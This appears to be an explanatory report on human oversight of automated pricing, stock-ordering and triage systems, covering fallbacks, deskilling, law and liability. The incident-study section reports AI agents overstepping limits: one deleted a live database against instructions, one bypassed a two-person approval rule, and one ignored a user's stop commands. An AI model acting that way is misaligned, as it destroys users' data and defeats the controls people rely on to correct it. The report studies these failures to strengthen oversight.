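False alarms can do harm because they stop a system that is working. If a shop freezes its prices while its suppliers raise theirs, it may sell at a loss. In the earlier stock example, the shop sold 10 units a day, ordered once a week up to a level of 117 and waited three days for delivery. If an automatic stop cancels one order, the 117 units have to last 17 days instead of 10, and the shop loses about 53 sales. Repeating the usual order of 70 units would avoid this, unless demand has collapsed or the faulty system has already placed that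 order.

When triage software stops, patients are left in an unsorted queue. The practice in Sutton Coldfield received more than 130 requests a day. If its software stopped and a doctor needed two minutes to sort each request, sorting a day's requests would take more than four hours. A practice that can't spare a doctor for that long needs another plan, such as sending patients to the telephone line, provided the line can handle them.

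The conditions that trigger a fallback can also make it fail, as happened in Australia's wholesale electricity market. The Australian Energy Market Commission's *June 2022 administered pricing event* lists the limits in force at the time. No single price could exceed 15,100 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. If the prices over seven days added up to more than 1,359,100 dollars, a fallback cap of 300 dollars applied. Since the market sets a price every five minutes, seven and a half hours at the maximum price would be enough to trigger the cap.

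Power companies changed their bids on 10 June as the seven-day total approached the threshold, according to the *June 2022 series of events and reports* from the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). After the cap took effect on 12 June, companies offered less electricity and reserves ran short, and AEMO had to suspend the market from 15 to 24 June. AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics report for Q2 2022* puts the average price that quarter at 264 dollars, so the cap was only slightly above an ordinary price while fuel was expensive. Companies could claim compensation for their costs, but this did not prevent the shortfall. Power station outages and high winter demand also contributed. Similarly, if a retailer freezes prices on a marketplace where other firms sell, those firms could withdraw their goods.

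*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a separate fallback for each city service, tested in drills and simulations before use. For example, when the software that controls traffic lights fails, the lights switch to fixed timings that always give pedestrians a turn. A deployer can also choose the fallback decision in advance. In Oralytics, a digital-health study described in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025), the system used a preset decision whenever the algorithm could not retrieve its data. Deployers should mark such decisions in their records so that nobody later mistakes them for the model's own.

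### Supervising work that people no longer do

A fallback that relies on people works only if they can still do the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an automated system gradually makes people worse at supervising it. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, but it draws on decades of research on automation.

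They argue that watching a system that rarely fails is dull, and that people who have to approve a stream of requests soon stop reading them. Agents make this worse by producing plans and actions faster than anyone can examine them. A supervisor who has not followed the work then has to understand it during an emergency. Knight's staff could see the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.

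Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. A pricing manager who has set no prices for two years may have to start again when the market is most unusual. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers sometimes train systems on people's approvals. A system may learn to sound confident if tired supervisors approve any answer that does.

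Besides planting known errors and having supervisors record their own decision first, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff regularly do the task without AI and rotate between jobs. Managers should also not reward supervisors for approving more cases. These measures use up some of the time that automation saves. If nurses triage without software on one shift in ten, the hospital loses about a tenth of the time saved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors' attention is also workplace surveillance.

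Some people expect users to adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Advocates of human supervision reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts. They accept that better explanations would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely and may trust a system more because of an incorrect one. Others expect better-trained AI to make supervision unnecessary, but advocates say this depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

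The argument about speed is the most convincing for pricing and stock ordering, where a fault can spread through thousands of decisions before anyone understands it, and an automatic stop is the only practical defence. The evidence on lost skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment, and much of the recent research they cite concerns people using chatbots and coding tools. This evidence does not show how quickly a triage nurse or a pricing manager loses the ability to take over, so a deployer should test this in drills.

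### A study of 695 incidents

Requiring a person to take part in every step does not remove these failures either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases and identified 12 types of failure between people and AI systems. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system took the lead. All 12 types occurred at both levels. The table gives the counts for the types most closely related to monitoring and control. One incident can belong to several types.

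| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 114 | 38 |
| The user could not easily pause or restrict the system | 45 | 36 |
| People saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop or take over failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| People came to depend on the system | 49 | 5 |

The sharpest contrast is in lack of time to intervene, which was a factor in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, a program at an Australian telecommunications firm kept sending out technicians by mistake even after staff tried to stop it.

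These figures do not show whether autonomy makes failures more or less common, because nobody knows how many systems of each kind ran without incident. Public databases over-represent severe cases, consumer products and stories in English, and they seldom include errors that a company caught itself. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total.

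The finding that all 12 types occur at both levels also depends partly on how Wang and colleagues built their categories. Two-thirds of the incidents in their collection were low autonomy, and a collection made up mostly of autonomous systems might have produced different categories. Most of the cases they describe involve chatbots, coding agents and other general software rather than pricing, stock ordering or triage.

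The individual cases are more useful to a deployer than the counts because they show how controls fail. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had told it to change nothing. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service down for about 13 hours. Because an agent can act against its instructions, hard limits have to be in a separate program that the agent cannot change. The agent also should not have an employee's full access.

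Users also often had no option between letting a system run and switching it off. A retailer could build in intermediate controls, such as blocking all price rises while still allowing cuts, or stopping one category of products. It should test each control while the system is busy. A director at Meta sent stop commands from her phone to an agent that was deleting her emails, but they did not work. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had deleted more than 200.

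## What the law requires

Few laws restrict automatic stock orders, because an order for detergent is not a decision about a person. Triage and pricing are regulated more closely, because a triage decision affects someone's health and a price may depend on data about the buyer or from competitors. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
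| EU: Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation | Significant decisions about a person made solely by automated means | In force since May 2018 |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced Article 22 | The same decisions, with looser conditions | In force since February 2026 |
| EU: high-risk duties in the AI Act | Emergency-call and emergency triage systems, among others | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
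| US: guidance on clinical decision support | Which software counts as a medical device | Revised in January 2026, not binding |
| US: federal policy on personalised pricing | Undisclosed use of personal data to set prices | Proposed in August 2026 |
| New York: disclosure law | Prices that an algorithm sets using personal data | In force since November 2025 |
| Maryland: 2026 law | Use of personal data to raise food prices | Enacted |
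| Connecticut: 2026 law | Personalised price increases in retail generally | In-store limits began on 1 October 2026 |
| EU: new Product Liability Directive | Harm from defective products, including software | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Automated decisions about people in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban with exceptions, so it applies even if a patient hasn't objected.

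A deployer may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the deployer needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

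Zalando sets prices by product rather than by customer, so Article 22 does not apply to them. In their joint guidance, European data protection authorities write that a personalised price could have a significant effect if it is so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a product, as could a decision that affects access to health services. Software that controls which appointments a patient can book therefore probably needs one of Article 22's exceptions. A symptom checker whose advice the patient is free to ignore is less likely to need one.

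Article 22 can apply even if a person makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and supplied the scores to lenders. When a person who had been refused a loan challenged SCHUFA, the agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

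By the same reasoning, if nurses almost always follow a triage score, its supplier could be making the decision. The court did not say how often a person must depart from a score for the decision to count as their own. The data protection authorities expect the review to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. A hospital could gather some evidence that its reviewers meet this standard by recording overrides and planting known errors among the cases.

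In February 2025 the court also ruled on what a deployer has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the assessment had used and how, and that sending her the formula would not be enough.

### The British change of 2025

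The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. For most significant decisions, a deployer no longer needs to qualify for one of the three exceptions. It must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human reviewer if they ask for one.

This makes it easier for a British retailer to personalise prices without review, but changes much less for a family doctor's practice. Decisions that use health data still need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A practice like the one in New Malden, where software allocates 91% of appointments without staff, would need to meet one of these conditions if assigning an appointment is a significant decision. Whether a routine check-up counts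 is debatable, but an appointment for a patient with chest pain much more clearly does.

The Act classes a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can issue regulations on what this means, so the boundary between advice and automation could change without another Act of Parliament.

### Triage under the EU's AI Act

Most requirements of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate emergency calls, set the priority of ambulances or triage patients in emergency health care. The Copenhagen software that listens for cardiac arrests would probably count as high-risk. The category also includes pricing for life and health insurance, but not ordinary retail pricing or stock ordering.

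Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals and ambulance services that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the systems perform, and keep the logs for at least six months.

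These rules do not require a person to approve each triage level. A hospital might satisfy the Act by having a nurse supervise a whole waiting room with the power to overrule any level, provided the arrangement suits the risk. But the Act does not set a rate at which supervisors must catch errors. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people who are trained in AI and have the power to reject wrong advice can still accept it. A hospital could therefore formally comply even if its supervisors rarely catch errors.

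The definition of AI also leaves a gap, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Most of the symptom checkers that researchers have tested on real patients work this way, and they can miss a heart attack as easily as a learned model can. Software that sorts routine requests at a family doctor's surgery may also fall outside the category, since the Act refers to emergency care.

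Developers and hospitals had until 2 August 2026 to meet the duties for triage systems, but the EU postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that already need safety certification, the deadline is August 2028. Until these duties apply, Article 22 is the main EU rule on whether a person must take part in a triage decision, and separate medical-device law covers the safety of the software.

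### American rules for software that advises or acts

The US has no general equivalent of Article 22. For health software, much depends on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. Congress exempted some software in 2016, on four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
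- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that acts alone and symptom checkers that advise patients directly cannot meet the last two conditions, because neither advises a professional. The exemption therefore does not apply to either, although the FDA may decide not to enforce the rules against software that poses little risk.

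Software that only advises a professional does not always qualify for the exemption. The FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026, that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the software's advice. Software that flags a possible heart attack for an emergency nurse would therefore probably be a device, even if the nurse makes every decision. The revision was more lenient toward software that gives only one recommendation. The agency said it would not enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

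The exemption depends on whether the professional is able to check the reasons, so software could stay exempt even if its users stopped checking them, as long as its design and intended use had not changed.

Software regulated as a medical device can still be allowed to act alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye and decides whether a patient with diabetes should see a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the pictures. The developer first had to test it in a study of 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild eye disease and about 90% of those without it. Its task is narrower than emergency triage, and a patient can usually wait days for the specialist.

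### Prices based on personal data

Since May 2022, EU sellers have had to tell online shoppers when an automated system has personalised a price. Sellers may still personalise prices, and the notice doesn't have to state what other shoppers would pay.

The US Federal Trade Commission proposed a similar approach in a draft policy on 19 August 2026. Businesses would have to disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for the personalisation and the types of data they used. Failure to do so is "likely to constitute an unfair or deceptive act or practice", according to the draft as quoted in FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026).

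The draft describes how the FTC intends to apply an existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and adds no new offence. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the FTC has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to none. They later extended the public comment period to 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). In October the Los Angeles Times still described the draft as a proposal.

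New York law already requires a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general can seek up to 1,000 dollars for each violation. Retailers challenged the law as a breach of free speech, but a federal judge dismissed their case in October 2025, and the state began enforcing the law the following month.

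In 2026, Maryland went beyond requiring disclosure and restricted how food retailers and delivery services use personal data to set higher food prices, according to a consultancy's summary on Mondaq. Connecticut requires disclosure of personalised price increases online, and since 1 October 2026 has limited some uses of personal data in shops. The Los Angeles Times reports that Connecticut's law covers a wider range of retail goods than Maryland's, and that New Jersey has also restricted personalised grocery prices. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, so a national chain may have to follow several sets of rules for the same product.

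The Maryland and New Jersey laws make exceptions for certain loyalty discounts and other promotions. Suppose a shop wants one customer to pay 10 dollars for coffee and another to pay 12. It could set the price at 10 and use the second customer's shopping history to raise hers, or set the price at 12 and send the first customer a two-dollar coupon. Each customer pays the same amount either way, though the coupon method lets everyone see the highest price. A law that restricts increases and exempts discounts may allow only the coupon.

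Price tests that are random, as Instacart said its tests were, fall outside these rules if they use no personal data. Basing prices on a customer's location is riskier. California prosecutors sued the retailer Target in 2022, alleging that its app raised prices once shoppers entered a store. Target said it did not personalise prices using customers' data or behaviour. It agreed to pay 5 million dollars and accepted a ban on using location technology to increase prices.

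### Pricing software that competitors share

A company's pricing can also break the law when it uses no data about buyers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree on prices, a court can find the agreement illegal without examining whether it harmed anyone. Section 1 does not apply if each competitor sets a high price independently, even after watching the others, because there is no agreement. Companies whose pricing programs separately learn to avoid price wars, as in the simulations of tacit collusion, may therefore cost customers a great deal without breaking this law.

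Plaintiffs can more easily allege an agreement when one supplier sells the same software to several competitors. They describe the supplier as the hub of a wheel and the competitors as its spokes. They then have to show a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves.

The US government and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department, the software used confidential data from competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. The government also accused RealPage of trying to monopolise the market for such software. In a court filing, the Justice Department (2025) argued that rival suppliers could not compete unless they collected similar data from landlords.

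RealPage agreed to a settlement on 24 November 2025, subject to court approval. The terms would stop its software from using competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent reductions, and a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied.

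The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage included no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. Landlords could still have the software's recommendations accepted automatically, but only if they switched that feature on themselves, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*. The terms allow pricing without human review but restrict the software's use of competitors' data. The settlement did not end separate cases brought by states and tenants.

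### Las Vegas and Atlantic City hotels

Guests of Las Vegas hotels sued several hotel companies and Cendyn, which supplied GuestRev, a program that recommends room prices. A central issue was the legal weight of an override. Hotels could let the program upload its prices automatically, and staff needed special permission to override them. Cendyn claimed in its marketing that customers accepted 90% of the recommendations.

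The trial judge, Miranda Du (2024), dismissed *Gibson et al v. MGM Resorts International et al* on 8 May 2024, partly because the hotels did not have to accept the software's recommendations and often rejected them. The guests had weakened their argument by quoting a witness who described a "never-ending battle" to stop customers from overriding the software. Du also noted that the hotels had adopted GuestRev at different times over about 10 years, and that the guests had not plausibly alleged any exchange of confidential data.

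The guests had argued that GuestRev improved by learning from every hotel's data. Du accepted the defence's comparison with a lawyer who improves with experience from each client but does not reveal one client's secrets to the next or create an agreement between them.

On 15 August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, upheld the dismissal. The guests had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, so the court considered only whether each hotel's licence to use the software restrained trade. Judge Carlos Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, concluded that the licences did not, because a hotel that buys pricing advice can still compete on price. He compared the software to a market research firm that advises several hotels about what their guests want.

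Bea limited what this meant for overrides in two footnotes. In one, he wrote that the freedom to reject recommendations would not protect hotels that had all agreed to follow them. In the other, he left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a supplier binding control over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*. Its refusal ended the appeal but did not endorse Bea's reasoning.

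Three months later, a different appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City and software from the same supplier. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), it reversed a trial judge who had found no sign of an agreement among the hotels. It was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price-fixing by algorithm go forward, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

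| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim before the appeals court | Each hotel's licence restrained trade | The hotels conspired through the software |
| Competitors' confidential data | No claim that the software shared or pooled it | The software allegedly processed it together |
| Recommendations accepted, by the supplier's account | 90% | 90% |
| Result | Dismissed | Sent back to the trial court |

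In the Atlantic City case, the appeals court decided only that the guests' allegations, if proven, could support a finding of conspiracy. The two appeals courts answered different questions, so their rulings conflict less than they appear to. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as a significant factor in such cases. In a California case, the defendants won after the evidence showed that their software did not combine competitors' confidential data, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq.

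An override of the software's price recommendation is useful evidence that a firm sets its own prices, but it does not make shared software lawful. If a hotel accepts 900 of 1,000 recommendations, the 100 changes may show that its staff use their own judgement, or they may be small exceptions to an agreed scheme. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the government argued during the Las Vegas appeal that competitors can break the law by agreeing on a starting price, even if each is free to depart from it. The Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction on those grounds in 1960, in a case where car dealers had agreed to use a common price list that did not bind them.

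A firm loses this evidence if it stops reviewing prices, and weakens it if it makes overrides difficult. A firm using shared software can reduce the risk further by finding out what data the software uses and choosing a supplier that relies only on the firm's own records and public prices. California has had a law specifically about shared pricing algorithms since January 2026. It bans coercing a business into adopting a price such an algorithm recommends, and makes it easier for price-fixing claims to survive an early motion to dismiss.

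A firm that uses its own pricing software can also face a lawsuit. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, partly over a tool called Project Nessie, which allegedly found products whose prices Amazon could raise because competitors would probably follow. The FTC claims the tool produced more than $1 billion in excess profits. Amazon says the FTC misrepresents the tool and that it was meant to stop price-matching from making prices unsustainably low. The trial is due in 2027.

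### Liability for defective software

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but they have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's old directive, from 1985, covered software. Under the new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

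The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A patient sent home during a heart attack because of faulty triage software could claim compensation. An overcharged shopper could not, and a shop whose repricing program sold its stock for a penny would have to rely on its contract with the software supplier.

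Patients would struggle to prove a defect in a model that they cannot inspect, so the directive makes this easier. If a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

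Courts will still have to decide what counts as a defect in software that is expected to make some mistakes. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Suppose triage software misses 1% of critical patients and nurses miss 3%. The manufacturer would argue that its product is safer than the alternative. A patient the software missed could reply that any nurse would have recognised their symptoms. The software's lower average error rate does not settle whether the public should have to accept that mistake.

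Manufacturers also cannot avoid liability by showing that the software was safe when they released it, if the defect came from a later update or from missing security updates that were under their control. A hospital is not normally the manufacturer, but it could become one by building software for its own use or substantially modifying a supplier's product. Retraining a model might count as a substantial modification, but moving a threshold within the range the supplier allows probably would not.

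The directive does not bind the UK. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the older European rules, and it is unclear how far that Act covers software supplied without a physical device.

### When a hospital relies on a tool

A patient can also sue the hospital for negligence. They must show that the hospital owed them a duty of care, that its care fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused the harm. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025, so each country still applies its own rules. Few courts have ruled on triage software, so lawyers mostly reason from cases about decisions made by people.

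Under English law, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of clinicians would have acted in the same way, provided that their view is logically defensible. A nurse who accepts a low triage level from well-tested software might pass this test if nothing about the patient contradicts it. If the patient is visibly struggling to breathe, the software's answer is unlikely to be a defence. A nurse who overrides the software takes a similar risk, because a lawyer can later point out if the software was right. In both cases, it helps if the nurse has recorded the reasons for the decision.

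When no nurse reviews the case, the patient can challenge the hospital's own decisions. A court could examine how the hospital chose the software, whether it tested the software on local patients, where it set the threshold and what it did after an alarm. A shadow run in which the software missed none of 300 critical patients would help the hospital much more than a supplier's brochure, particularly after the published failures of the first Epic sepsis model.

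An English case shows that a hospital can be liable even if no clinician has seen the patient. In 2010 Michael Darnley arrived at an emergency department in Croydon with a head injury. The receptionist told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours, although a triage nurse would normally have seen him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at home and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the hospital trust was negligent because it gave him misleading information. A hospital whose software wrongly told a patient it was safe to wait would have difficulty arguing that only clinicians have a duty not to mislead patients.

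American hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence. In many states they also have their own duty to choose and supervise staff and equipment carefully, and that duty could extend to software. Following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court found the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. If software becomes clearly better than dispatchers at recognising cardiac arrests, a patient could make the same argument against an ambulance service that does not use it.

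Proving that the hospital's mistake caused the harm can be the hardest part of a negligence claim. In *Gregg v Scott*, which the House of Lords decided in 2005, a doctor's mistake delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of recovery from 42% to 25%. He received nothing for the lost chance, because he would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment. Under-triage could reduce many patients' chances in the same way, and the hospital might not have to compensate any of them. Its legal costs would then understate the harm, so it should not use them to decide how cautious the software should be.

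## Deciding who answers for a wrong decision

A court can order a hospital to pay a patient whom its software wrongly sent home. The money does not tell the patient why it happened, and the hospital may keep using the same setting the next day. People use the word "accountability" for at least four things that can follow a wrong decision:

- Someone explains how the decision came about.
- Someone with the power to change the result corrects it.
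- Someone compensates the person harmed.
- Someone takes the blame, because others judge that they should have acted differently.

A deployer can provide one of these without the others. A shop can refund a customer without knowing what went wrong, and an inquiry can explain a death that was nobody's fault. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the subject differently, separating the explanations that people owe each other from those that public bodies owe citizens, and adding a duty to prevent harm. It also points out that people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful. For the patient, though, correction and compensation are usually more urgent, and both can happen before everyone agrees about blame.

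### Whether a learning system leaves nobody to blame

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. Normally, the manufacturer gives the operator a manual describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer if it does not.

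A machine that keeps learning in use does not fit this arrangement, because its behaviour depends partly on what has happened to it since it left the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic and leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold it responsible.

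Matthias also rejects the remedy of having an expert check each decision, because nobody would need the machine if an expert always came with it. Another of his examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist.

Critics reply that somebody chose to use the system. A hospital that installs software with a known miss rate of 1% cannot predict which patients the software will miss, but it knows there will be some. Matthias partly agrees, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. But he denies that a statistic about a machine's overall performance determines who is responsible for a particular error.

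The dispute is therefore about whether foreseeing a rate of errors is enough for blame. It often is. A haulage company that makes its drivers work without sleep is to blame for a crash even though it could not have known which lorry would be involved. But that company had a safer alternative. If a hospital chose triage software because it missed fewer patients than nurses did, and the hospital tested and monitored the software properly, a patient the software missed may deserve compensation even though nobody did anything wrong. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

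His argument also applies to few of the systems described so far, because their developers usually decide when to retrain them and can test the new version first. It applies best to a pricing program that learns by trial and error while setting real prices.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who have replied to Matthias into people who doubt the responsibility gap exists, people who accept it without much concern and people who consider it a serious problem. Tigard, who wrote *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), is clearly one of the doubters. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues for the opposite of a gap, in which many people are responsible for the same harm.

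Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take a middle position. They observe that it was hard to find a culprit in large organisations long before machine learning, because many people each contributed a little to the result. AI makes the problem worse by involving more companies and by using models that are hard to explain.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome, because a machine can relieve people of a tragic choice. A doctor with one bed and two critically ill patients might be glad to let software choose, although someone still has to write the rule it follows. Danaher's argument does not excuse avoidable errors.

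### Blaming the software

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total and applied in time, but the airline refused a refund.

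In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded the customer, Moffatt, $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

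The airline never explained how its chatbot worked, and Rivers did not need to know, because he only had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. The case carries little weight as a precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. But the case shows that a tribunal can settle compensation without deciding whether software can be responsible.

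### Blaming the nearest person

A deployer that cannot blame its software may still blame an employee. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person nearest the machine protects the reputation of the technology.

In one of her cases, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 on its way from Brazil to France in 2009. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and some automatic protections switched off. One pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it to recover from a stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the measurement as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the measurement became valid again and the warning returned, which made the right action seem wrong. The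 plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could freeze, and it had begun replacing them on this model, though not yet on this plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The autopilot counted as working correctly because its certification required it only to give the pilots a specified time to take over.

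The pilots were partly to blame. Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. She chose famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so these cases do not show how often the wrong person takes the blame.

In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame rather than the technicians. The technicians could learn that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. A hospital that announces the cause of an error on the day it happens is more likely to blame the wrong person.

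Hospitals can unintentionally make a nurse take the blame for automated decisions she had little time to check. If she officially supervises 400 of them in an eight-hour shift, she has at most 72 seconds for each, yet her name on the record makes it look as if she checked them all.

### Rules that require a person

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably carry out the checks these policies require, for much the same reasons that reviewers accept wrong advice and reject good advice.

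He also argues that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about systems that nobody should be using, and by moving the blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software matched him with the wrong person. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said the software had not failed, although he had admitted it was wrong 96% of the time.

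Green would make the institution justify the system before using it. A public agency would publish its evidence that the algorithm suits the decision, that it is accurate and fair, and that any planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body, such as a city council, would then approve or reject the system. The more a decision depends on judgement about an individual, the smaller the part software should play. By this standard, a detergent order is a good candidate for automation. Emergency triage should stay mainly with people, who should use software only as far as tests show it helps.

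Green does not want algorithms to decide alone, and there are good reasons to keep a person involved. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, describes a system that assessed whether ill people qualified for a carer. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for an amputee. The chapter argues that a person making the decision could have recognised what the form left out. People affected by a decision can also tell a person about an error, whereas software may have nowhere to enter it. Green cites an evaluation of a child-protection tool in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes.

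His proposal also leaves out private companies, since no city council votes on a shop's pricing software. A company's board could demand the same evidence, but it has a financial interest in approving the software.

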